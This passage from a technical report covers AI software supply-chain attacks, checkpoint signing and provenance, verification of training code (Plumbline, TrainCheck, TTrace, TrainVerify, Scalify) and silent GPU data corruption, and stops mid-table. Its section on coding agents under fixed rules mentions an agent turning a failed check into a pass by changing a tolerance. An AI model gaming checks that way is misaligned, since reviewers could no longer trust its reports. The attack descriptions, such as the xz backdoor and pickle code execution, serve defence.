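The table compares the main controls. Trusted Publishing, PyPI's replacement for stored upload tokens, gives a short-lived token to one named build workflow.

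| Control | LiteLLM, March | Lightning, April | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| User installs from an older lock file with hashes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| User waits three days before installing | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| User requires a valid signature | No signature to check | No signature to check | Malware passes |
| Project pins its build tools by hash | Blocks the route through Trivy | Unknown | No effect |
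| Project uses Trusted Publishing and deletes old tokens | Blocks the stolen token | Blocks it if Snyk is right | Already in use |

Lock files and cooldowns, the two controls that work in every column, take little effort, and users can apply them without help from the project. But a lock file protects only until somebody updates it, and a cooldown depends on other people finding the malware within three days. Trend Micro's account of the March discovery suggests that the discovery was partly luck.

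Trusted Publishing needs the isolation in step 2 to be effective, because a compromised scanner that runs in the same job as the upload may be able to request its own short-lived token. The control missing in the October attack was simpler. Staff had not revoked a key they already knew they had exposed.

Having fewer dependencies also helps. When attackers compromised Mistral AI's Python package in May, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs that package.

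### Whether the attackers altered any models

None of the advisories reports altered weights, training data or model outputs. The attackers' known behaviour points to theft. Jensen and Wang found that in October the attackers looked mainly for tokens that give access to model providers. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, they were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finding that activity in the Lightning attack was limited to "a small number of devices".

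This is weak evidence that no model changed, because the advisories describe searches for stolen credentials and malicious files, not comparisons of victims' checkpoints with earlier copies. The attackers could have used the stolen credentials to access the storage where a company keeps its weights, and the Lightning malware could write to repositories that might contain training code. An affected company should compare its checkpoints and code with hashes it recorded before the attack. The hashes need to have been stored where the stolen credentials gave no access, or the attackers could have replaced them too.

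### Provenance and the xz backdoor

A maintainer can also publish a malicious package through the normal release process. In February 2024 a maintainer of xz, a compression library in most Linux distributions, released a version with a backdoor that could let its author run commands on other people's servers. The maintainer, who used the name Jia Tan, had spent more than two years earning the project's trust.

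The public Git repository contained the harmful code, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle that distributions download and build. Such archives often include generated files that aren't in the repository, so an extra script didn't look strange. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor five weeks later while investigating why remote logins took half a second longer than usual.

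Several of the controls above would have failed here. Jia Tan's signature on the archive was valid, and a three-day cooldown would have expired a month before the backdoor was discovered. A reproducible build that started from the archive would have produced the same backdoored library every time. The useful check was to compare the archive with the repository. LiteLLM did something similar after its March incident, when it checked earlier releases against the corresponding Git commits.

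Provenance records make such comparisons routine. in-toto, an open standard, defines a signed statement that lists the hashes of some files and records a claim about them, for example that a certain workflow built them from a certain commit. A project can also sign a layout, which lists the permitted steps and who may perform each one. A verifier checks that the right party signed each step and that the step's input files have the same hashes as the previous step's output files.

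SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades how far a user can trust such a record.

| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A provenance record exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps |

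A user who insisted on level 2 provenance from a project's usual workflow would have rejected the March and April uploads, which came from outside it. The same user would have rejected an xz archive made on the maintainer's own computer. The October release would have been harder to catch because it came from the right workflow. Its provenance might have listed the attackers' repository among the inputs, but SLSA doesn't require a complete list of inputs even at level 3, and someone would have had to compare the listed repository with the expected one.

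Adoption is uneven. PyPI began accepting signed provenance statements in late 2024, but pip, its standard installer, did not check them at the time. In the spring of 2026, Lightning was still publishing with a stored token, and LiteLLM listed SLSA provenance among its plans.

### Checkpoint files that run code

Verification has to come before loading, because loading some checkpoint files can run an attacker's program. PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can make Python import and call a function. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run commands on the machine that loads it, with the same access to data and credentials as the person who loaded it.

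Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader by default accepts only the few kinds of object that a set of weights needs. This reduces the risk that loading a file will run malicious code, but it relies on the filter having no flaws. Researchers found a flaw in earlier versions that let a crafted file run code even when the user had turned the restriction on.

Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, developed the safetensors format, which stores tensors without any executable code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header that follows, which lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. A loader only has to check the positions and copy the numbers.

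Safetensors doesn't make the whole download safe. A model with an unusual architecture may require the user to run Python code from its repository. Training checkpoints often store the optimizer's state in a separate pickle file even when the weights are in safetensors. Converting an untrusted pickle file to safetensors requires loading it once, which is best done on an isolated machine without credentials. The conversion doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

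### One checkpoint from training to server

Suppose the customer-service company has finished training and has a folder containing its 140 GB model in 30 safetensors files, a tokenizer and some settings. The OpenSSF's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, treats the folder as one object. It hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list, either with Sigstore or with the company's own key. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 140 GB takes less than two and a half minutes.

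The training job should sign the checkpoint folder before the files leave the machine. When the converter receives them, it recomputes the hashes and stops if a file has changed or is missing. Conversion produces new files that the old signature doesn't cover, so the converter has to sign those too, with a provenance record that contains the hashes of the checkpoint it read and of the container image it ran in. Quantization needs its own signature and provenance record for the same reason. The server can then follow the records from the files on its disk back to the training job.

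The deployment settings should name the exact hash of the approved model and the identity expected to sign it, and the server must check both as well as the signature's validity. If the server checked only that the signature was valid, an attacker with access to storage could put back last year's model, which is also validly signed, along with any faults that led the company to replace it.

If every check passes, the company knows that the files on the server are the ones its quantization job signed, and it has a signed account of where they came from. It doesn't know that any step worked correctly. A converter that swaps the rows and columns of a matrix will sign the damaged weights, and they will pass verification at every later handover. If the converter fails to write the file of sampling settings, the signed list won't include it. An attacker who changes the weights before the training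 job signs them also gets a valid signature.

Few models come with such signatures. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but Hugging Face does not require uploaded models to be signed. A company that downloads an unsigned model can still record its hashes right away and use them to detect later changes, but it has to trust the first download.

The chain of verification ends when the inference engine reads the files. The engine may rearrange or quantize the weights again as it loads them into GPU memory, and the signed list contains no hash for the result. Customers also can't tell from the signature alone which model is answering them. For that, the provider would have to add something like hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

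## Testing training code before a long run

Developers have to test the training code to find out whether the training job computes the right weights, because signing a checkpoint can't show this. It's better to test before the full run, since a developer who finds a fault afterwards must either accept a worse model or pay to train again.

### Why a falling loss isn't enough

The loss is an average penalty over the tokens the model should predict. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the probability shrinks. The loss falls whenever updates improve these predictions, even if the model is learning from the wrong tokens, because the framework computes the loss from those same tokens. A fault in a small part of the model also has little effect on the loss, since training still improves the other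 weights.

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had a fault of this sort. Hugging Face trained it on 384 GPUs over three and a half months in 2022. Several GPUs each kept a copy of certain small layers, and the copies had to stay identical. The optimizer was supposed to clip the gradients (scale down unusually large ones), but a bug made it clip the gradients for these layers on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Training with Confidence* that the loss looked normal and that developers noticed the bug only after 10 days, while investigating another error. The researchers recreated the bug in a small model and merged the copies, which is necessary to produce a single checkpoint. Merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

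Comparing a run's loss with that of a correct run can reveal a fault, but this can take hours. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a correct program alongside one that looked up the wrong entries in its table of token vectors when several GPUs shared the table. The two loss curves took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%. Comparing the accuracy of finished models can miss a fault that lowers it by a percentage point or two, because identical runs also vary. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points.

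Teams still rely on such evidence. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a team that moved DeepSeek-R1 to another training framework to adapt it for advertising tasks. After the team matched each operation's settings to those of the Hugging Face version, the two versions scored within 0.7 percentage points of each other on a coding test and within 0.3 on a test of general knowledge. The team also trained a Mistral model in both frameworks and got matching results, and DeepSeek-R1's loss fell steadily. The team concluded that its checkpoint conversion and distributed optimizer introduced no hidden faults. That conclusion is too strong, because benchmark scores test how the model computes its answers but not how the optimizer changes the weights, and the BLOOM run also had a normal loss curve.

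### Averaging the averages

A common error in gradient accumulation can produce a healthy-looking training curve even though the calculation is wrong. A GPU often lacks the memory to process all the examples for one update at once. With gradient accumulation, the framework splits them into micro-batches, processes these in turn, adds up their gradients and then changes the weights once.

Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens that count towards the loss, with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90, with a mean of 1.0. The correct loss is the mean over all 100 tokens:

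(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

A framework that averages the two means instead gets (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5.

The gradient is wrong in the same way, which matters more than the error in the reported loss. Each token should have a weight of 1/100. Averaging the means gives each token in the short micro-batch a weight of 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, which is five times too large. Each token in the long one gets 1/2 × 1/90 = 1/180, a little over half of what it should have. The model therefore learns too much from short replies and too little from long ones. The loss still falls, because every token still moves the model's parameters towards predicting it. The two formulas agree when all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, so a test on examples of equal length won't catch the error.

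Several popular libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers, contained this mistake until October 2024. Users had noticed that accumulating gradients over small batches gave worse results than using one large batch of the same examples, although the two should differ only by rounding. The maintainers corrected the formula soon afterwards, but that didn't repair models already trained with the old one.

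The same error can occur when several GPUs each average their own tokens. Jiang, Fu and colleagues list two bugs that scaled the loss wrongly when GPUs shared the work in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers and users needed months of discussion to pinpoint one loss-scaling bug in Megatron-LM.

### Plumbline's checks, stage by stage

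A more reliable method is to compare each part of training with a reference, meaning an answer already known to be right. Amazon uses a system called Plumbline in production to do this for newly released models before teams train them. Its central rule is that no reference may come from the code under test. Wen and colleagues instead take references from the model's official files, the published training recipe, results calculated from a formula, independent implementations, and a run's saved state.

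Plumbline first checks the environment. The container image must contain the library versions the framework requires, and operations that combine numbers across GPUs must return the expected result on every GPU.

The data check needs no GPU. It runs every conversation in a set of test workloads through the framework's data pipeline, compares the tokens and labels with those from the official chat template and tokenizer, and fails if even one token differs.

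Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), a value that makes the result of any calculation using it NaN too. If the loader skips a parameter, the NaN remains and is easy to find. Plumbline then compares the loaded weights with the original checkpoint, and the model's structure with its official configuration.

After a resumed run loads its checkpoint, each GPU's state must be bitwise equal to its state right after the save. That state includes more than the weights. The save-and-resume faults were in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data, the optimizer's step count and a table of token vectors divided among GPUs.

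For example, resuming a run with the wrong step count can make the first update too large. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to compute an update. Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so Adam multiplies them by correction factors that depend on the step count. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, which are common for language models, the factors are 10 and 20 at step 1 and almost exactly 1 after a few hundred steps. If a resumed run restores both averages but restarts the step count at 1, its first update is therefore 10/√20, or about 2.2, times the right size.

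A tolerance on the loss would be a weaker test. NVIDIA's verification procedure for one of its libraries accepts a resumed run that stays within 1% of an uninterrupted one. Wen and colleagues' repeated runs of one model differed by at most 0.02%, so a fault that shifted the loss by 0.5% would pass NVIDIA's check despite being far larger than the variation between those runs.

To test the export, Plumbline trains for one step at a learning rate of 0. This step can't change any weights, so the exported weights must be bitwise equal to those in the original checkpoint. Plumbline then runs the same inference engine on both sets of weights and requires the same behaviour from each. The loading check is still necessary because two conversion errors can cancel out. If the loader swaps the rows and columns of a matrix and the exporter swaps them back, the exported file matches the original even though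 the model trained with the wrong matrix.

The optimizer check recomputes the loss in fp32 from the framework's logits, which would expose a loss wrongly computed as an average of averages. It also recomputes the weight update in fp64 from the framework's gradients. Both results must match the framework's to within rounding error. Because this tolerance could hide a real fault, the check also inserts a known fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects that fault.

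Recalculating the update also exposes the problem from the first section, where bf16 updates were too small to change the weights after rounding. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in fp32 and add the updates there. In that section's run, a weight near 0.01 would then change its bf16 value after six or seven steps in the same direction. The fp32 copy takes extra memory, so some frameworks offer an option to omit it.

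### Comparing gradients with a reference

Gradients need a different rule, because a correct framework and a correct reference will round differently. Plumbline trains the first few layers of the real model for one step, using enough layers to include every type. It repeats this for each setting the framework documents as supported, usually changing one at a time. The reference is normally the Hugging Face implementation, run in fp32 on a CPU with one document at a time, so it doesn't share the framework's GPU kernels, division of layers among GPUs, or packing of several documents into one sequence.

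For each group of parameters, such as those of the attention layers, the check computes the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖₂ / ‖g_ref‖₂

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference's, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It also measures two noise floors with the same formula. F₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the difference between the reference in bf16 and the reference in fp32. The group fails if

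s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

For example, if F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.01, the limit is 0.04. A framework that makes a whole group's gradient eight times too large gives s = 7, far above the limit. An error confined to a few parameters is harder to detect, because the formula divides by the length of the whole group's gradient.

Wen and colleagues tested the limit of 4 on three models and three frameworks. In runs with no known defect, the error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, it was at least 4.35 times the floor. The first figure is evidence that noise rarely causes a false alarm. The second is less informative because it includes only defects that failed the check, which must exceed 4 by definition, so it doesn't show how many real defects fell below the limit.

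### What the checks found

Amazon ran Plumbline on 13 combinations of framework and model in September and October 2026. The table sorts the 61 problems by what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | What found most of them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 | Data check |
| Layers failed when split among GPUs, packed or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Gradient comparison |
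| Training failed at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | Test runs |
| Optimizer updates were lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Comparisons with references (4), test runs (3) |
| Resumed state differed from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | Save-and-resume check |
| Conversion altered the checkpoint | 10 | 5 | Export check |
| Jobs on several machines hung or didn't start | 4 | 0 | Test runs |

Comparisons with references were the first checks to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. An agent reading the framework's code found two others first, and a test run found one. These counts depend partly on the order of the checks, since some of the quick ones run before the long ones. Stronger evidence for the comparisons is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed Plumbline's own tests of stable training, which include 100-step runs on three kinds of data.

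Those test runs are still necessary, because they found 20 of the 29 problems that did raise an error or stop the run. One model trained normally on short texts but ran out of memory at the second step on data that included a text of 67,877 tokens. Comparing a few layers on one machine might not have revealed this problem. The counts can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain.

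Tests of stable training aren't enough. The gpt-oss-20b loader from the first section swapped the rows and columns of some square matrices in the model's experts, small sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for any one token. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48 and still passed, because those tests check whether the loss behaves well, not whether its value is right. An agent noticed the swap while reading the conversion code, and the gradient comparison confirmed it.

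A simple test would also have caught this one. Before training starts, a developer can compute the loss on the same few texts with the loaded model and with the official implementation. The difference between 17.08 and 1.48 would have been obvious. Even a small team, such as the one building the customer-service assistant, can run this test along with the data check, the export at a learning rate of 0 and a comparison of saved and resumed states.

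### Agents under fixed rules

Running all this by hand for every new model would take a lot of work, so Amazon has coding agents do it. An agent reads the official release and the framework's documentation, plans the checks, runs them and looks for the cause of each failure. It can choose what to run, but each version of Plumbline fixes the pass and fail rules so that an agent can't turn a failure into a pass by changing a tolerance. If a comparison can't finish, the result is "inconclusive", not a pass.

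A human reviewer approves the plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and the reviewer then confirms it. If the reviewer accepts a new check prompted by a diagnosis, that check becomes part of the next version, which rechecks the stored records.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on eight machines with texts of up to 4,914 tokens, although it had trained on texts of a few hundred tokens. Each GPU that held the model's last layers had made one request for hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but the logs didn't show which operation was responsible. The gradient check on long texts reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines as the cause. Reading the code then led to an attention operation whose memory use grows faster than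 the length of the text. A formula for that operation's memory use matched the sizes of all 16 logged requests exactly. Finding the cause took about half an hour of one machine's time.

### When no reference exists

Plumbline gives no verdict without a trusted reference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation in the versions that Amazon tested, so the gradient check gave no verdict on its layers. Wen and colleagues considered two substitutes. The model's official inference code only calculates outputs (the forward pass), so it gives no gradients. Comparing each setting with the unchanged recipe gives gradients, but both runs use the same new code and could share the same mistake. Plumbline records this comparison but doesn't count it as a pass or a failure.

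The gradient check also can't detect bugs in the Hugging Face code when the framework itself runs that code, because the reference and the code under test are then the same. This gap may be large in practice. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which comparing CPU results with GPU results missed 30 of 31 silent bugs in deep learning libraries.

### Four other systems

Other tools use different trusted references. TrainCheck, from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues' paper, learns rules from runs that worked. TTrace compares a distributed program's intermediate results with those of the same program on one device. TrainVerify and Scalify try to prove that the two programs are equivalent. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Scalify on Amazon's software in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*.

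| System | What has to be right | Known bugs caught | New bugs found | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | The example runs | 18 of 20 | 6 | Usually under 2% more training time |
| TTrace | The single-device program | 11 of 11 | 3 | 54 seconds for one bug |
| TrainVerify | The single-device definition | 14 of 14 | 3 types | 8 to 9 hours for the largest models |
| Scalify | The single-device program and the rewrite rules | 17 of 19 | 5 | About 3 minutes for the largest models |

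The detection rates don't rank the systems, because each team chose its own set of bugs, mostly of the kind its method targets.

### Rules learned from working runs

TrainCheck records what happens in example programs presumed correct, such as a framework's official tutorials. It tests many candidate rules against these records, keeps those that hold, and works out when each applies. For the BLOOM bug, it learned from a run on two GPUs that full copies of a layer on different GPUs must be identical. In a recreation of the bug, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. Detectors that watched loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two of the same 20 errors.

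The rules also cause some false alarms. On programs with no known bugs, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues measured a false positive rate below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six examples. Developers still have to sort through the alarms. For one real bug, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the bug and many of the others concerned a function that the model never uses.

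TrainCheck's main weakness is that it learns only from what its examples contain. One bug involved expert layers, and only one of the 15 available tutorials for that framework trained a model with experts. TrainCheck also stores hashes of tensors instead of their values, so it can detect that two copies differ but can't check how large a value is. A gradient eight times too large on every GPU would satisfy a rule that all copies must match. The system doesn't work with PyTorch's compiler and can't inspect kernels written in other languages. It missed a step-counting error that ended training early and another error that damaged a checkpoint during saving.

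Hand-written rules don't require example runs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) offers 18 tests that need only a model and one batch of data. They check, for example, whether an update changes every trainable weight and whether the answer for one example depends on the others in its batch. The median test takes one second. The tests caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys inserted into 191 previously unseen models, but only three of 18 real silent errors from TrainCheck's collection were of a kind they could detect. The tests are worth running because they need so little time and data, but the 78% figure is weak evidence of how well they would catch bugs in real distributed training.

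### Comparing tensors with one device

TTrace can be more precise because it compares the values that the programs compute. It uses a version of the model small enough for a single GPU and gives the single-device and distributed programs the same starting weights and data. Both run for one step while TTrace collects the inputs, outputs and gradients of each module. It then reassembles the tensors that the distributed program split among GPUs and compares each with its single-device counterpart. It also reports when GPUs hold conflicting copies of a tensor that should be the same.

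TTrace sets its tolerance by running the single-device program a second time with the input changed by about one rounding error, and measuring how far the results move at each layer. Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that rounding errors in a transformer's outputs grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In the examples they plotted, rounding errors stayed close to the precision of bf16, while errors caused by bugs were about 100 times larger.

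A fault in an early layer also makes all the later results wrong, so a list of mismatches doesn't show where the fault is. TTrace therefore reruns the comparison with fresh, identical inputs for each module, so that only the faulty module gives a wrong result. Detecting the table lookup bug described earlier took less than a minute with TTrace and more than six hours with loss curves.

The theory assumes that each layer doesn't greatly magnify small changes, which the paper proves for newly initialized weights. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, so only measurements support the tolerance there. TTrace also can't find an error that both programs share, which is a serious limit for a new model because the single-device and distributed versions usually use the same new code for its layers. A single step on a small model can also miss faults that appear only at full size or after many steps.

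### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. Suppose a layer computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. When two GPUs share the work, one computes x₁w₁, the other computes x₂w₂, and they then add their results. TrainVerify treats x and w as symbols instead of numbers and uses a solver, a program that decides logical and algebraic questions, to check whether the split computation can ever give a different result from the original. Here it can't. If a programmer forgets the addition, the first GPU continues with x₁w₁ alone, and the solver returns an example where the results differ, such as x₂ = w₂ = 1.

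Proving that two arbitrary networks agree is intractable in the worst case, as the first section explained. TrainVerify's problem is easier because the two programs it compares use the same weights and have nearly the same structure. It divides them into matching stages and checks each stage separately, because the programs are equivalent if every stage is. It also shrinks the matrices, since every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula. Lu and colleagues prove that a result for the small matrices also holds at full size.

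With these simplifications, TrainVerify took eight hours to check a plan for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours to check a plan for training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. It needed no GPUs itself, but it needed a machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. These requirements are small compared with weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

The proof covers exact arithmetic and ignores rounding, so a plan that loses most of its weight updates to bf16 rounding would pass. Lu and colleagues also exclude errors in kernels, communication libraries and memory buffer handling, and they reduce the optimizer to a simple local update. They assume the single-device definition is correct. TrainVerify also needs a record of how the framework split each tensor. It gets this from nnScaler, a framework that plans the division of work automatically, but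 can't get it directly from Megatron-LM, where developers write the division into the code.

Scalify replaces most of the solver's work with rewrite rules, which turn parts of a calculation into equivalent ones. It applies the rules to both programs and keeps all the resulting forms in one structure that groups equivalent expressions. If the final outputs of the two programs are in the same group, the programs are equivalent. Models repeat the same layer many times, so Scalify reuses the result for one layer on all its copies. It checked the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

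This comparison, which makes Scalify look far faster than TrainVerify, isn't fair. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. The tasks also differ, since TrainVerify checked a complete training step, including gradients, while Scalify checked only the calculations for producing answers, on 32 processor cores. Zulkifli and colleagues say Scalify would work for training too, but they haven't shown it.

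A failed check is also less conclusive in Scalify. When Scalify accepts a pair of programs, they are equivalent, provided that its rules are correct. When it doesn't, the programs may still be equivalent and Scalify may lack a rule to show it, so a developer has to inspect the place it points to. The two known bugs it missed were in code outside the graph of operations that it analyses. One cut up the KV cache (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens) incorrectly.

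Neither proof can show that the single-device program matches the model its developers released. If someone copies a formula wrongly when adding a new model to a framework, the distributed version can reproduce the mistake exactly. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing implementations of a model from different frameworks. Independent implementations organise the same calculation in different ways, so a fixed list of rewrite rules may not be enough to show that they are equivalent. The method therefore looks for new rules during the check.

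## Confirming that the weights came from the declared run

The tests in the previous section can show that the training code is correct, but correct code can still yield the wrong weights. A chip may miscalculate during the run, or someone may use code or data other than what the developer declared. Repeating part of the training elsewhere can expose either problem, but only if two honest runs give the same result, which ordinary training runs don't.

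### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when defective hardware returns a wrong value without reporting an error. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU at ByteDance that sometimes failed at one matrix multiplication. The correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but in 920,000 repetitions the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. It failed only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

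Standard monitoring rarely detects such faults, because memory error correction protects stored data, not arithmetic. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that their error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked like those of healthy GPUs. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers reran the workloads that had revealed the faults, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million attempts.

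Large operators have published these figures:

| Operator | Scale | Reported corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Google, training Gemini | Not given | About one event every week or two |
| Meta, training Llama 3 | 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | 6 interruptions |
| Meta, a later job | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, from seven machines |
| ByteDance | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents, on 13 GPUs |

The Gemini and Llama 3 figures appear in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), and the later Meta figure appears in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The counts aren't directly comparable. Meta's 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, include other numerical failures. Both Meta figures also cover only faults that stopped the job, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible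 failure. ByteDance had one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is probably higher, since ByteDance checked only some of the calculations.

The visible damage can be small. In one of Meta's cases, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped above 10 million. Engineers traced those parameters to the server that had held them and found the fault there. Salpekar and colleagues report that such investigations took several hours to several days.

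### What corruption does to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty machine.

In pretraining, the error in a single step's gradient was at most 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient. The faulty and healthy machines had almost identical losses, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift about as fast as those on machines that made far more errors. A small error seems to be enough to send training down a different path, after which normal training widens the gap.

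Different weights aren't necessarily worse. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most of the faulty machines, it was about as accurate as on a healthy one, and its answers changed no more than when the researchers shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set, and accuracy was zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because every calculation ran on a faulty machine, whereas a large run might have only one such machine among thousands. But the pretraining runs were short, so the experiments may miss damage that errors would do over a longer run.

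Simulated faults allow more controlled experiments. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss, and others changed the weights permanently. Recomputing the latest step whenever a detector flagged a possible fault limited the damage. The value of such experiments depends on how realistic the faults are. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-centre GPU's circuits, found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so experiments that flip one bit at a time cover only some of these errors.

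Corruption can also affect a model that is already serving users. The serving engine vLLM keeps one copy of the KV cache for an opening that many prompts share. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in that copy. At 13 of the 16 bit positions, the model's answers stayed fluent but often changed, in one case from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The error persisted through all 100 later requests in each run, while prompts with a different opening were unaffected. In a separate test, a checksum on the shared copy caught all 120 flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura assume an attacker who can flip any chosen bit, which nobody has demonstrated for this cache. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed fix because they considered the attack implausible.

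### Finding the faulty chip

Operators screen machines before use and between jobs, for example with heavy multiplications or a short training run whose correct result they know. Screening is easy to organise but misses faults that appear only with particular inputs. Zheng and colleagues found that the manufacturer's tools detected 30% of their confirmed defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues detected two of their eight with tests that took hours, although an earlier ByteDance study had reported about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to their eight GPUs having already passed stress tests before joining the cluster. A detection rate therefore means little unless the operator says which machines it had removed beforehand.

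Duplicate computation catches more. When a job shows a symptom such as a jump in the loss, Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data from the last checkpoint, and compares hashes of the values that pass between groups of layers. The hashes match exactly if both halves are healthy, so a mismatch identifies a suspect group of machines. Training resumes without that group within an hour, and a finer comparison then finds the defective GPU. The system caught every confirmed defective GPU in production data and 91% of injected faults, and added less than 4% to training time. But SDCHunter starts only after a visible symptom, and 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues counted had none.

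Checksums can run continuously. Suppose a GPU multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The check computes the same totals from the original matrices. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by the column (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, its second row would have added up to 94, and the check would have failed. For large matrices, the check takes little compute because it multiplies by a single column.

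Rounding makes the two totals differ even on healthy chips. Ma and colleagues found that checksums couldn't reliably separate faults from this noise. Lei and colleagues succeeded by adding up the fp32 values that the GPU holds before it rounds them to bf16. In their tests, fp32 totals revealed errors about 10,000 times smaller than bf16 totals did. When the totals don't match, their system, AEGIS, saves a small part of the calculation, repeats it when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the two results aren't bitwise equal.

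Training frameworks save memory by discarding some intermediate values and recomputing them when they calculate the gradients, so AEGIS also compares fingerprints of the two versions. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance, and the checksums found the other six. Lei and colleagues applied checksums to only a sample of the calculations, which kept the whole system's slowdown of training to 0.86%. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

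Repeating a calculation on the same GPU can't expose a fault that gives the same wrong answer each time, but comparing results from two different GPUs can. Lei and colleagues write that all the faults they observed were intermittent, but their method is better at finding intermittent faults than constant ones. Zheng and colleagues report that some of their GPUs failed in every replay.

### Making two runs identical

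Comparing bits across machines works only if machines without faults produce the same bits. Changing the order in which numbers are added can change the result (see the first section), and during training that order can change for several reasons.

| Cause | What changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
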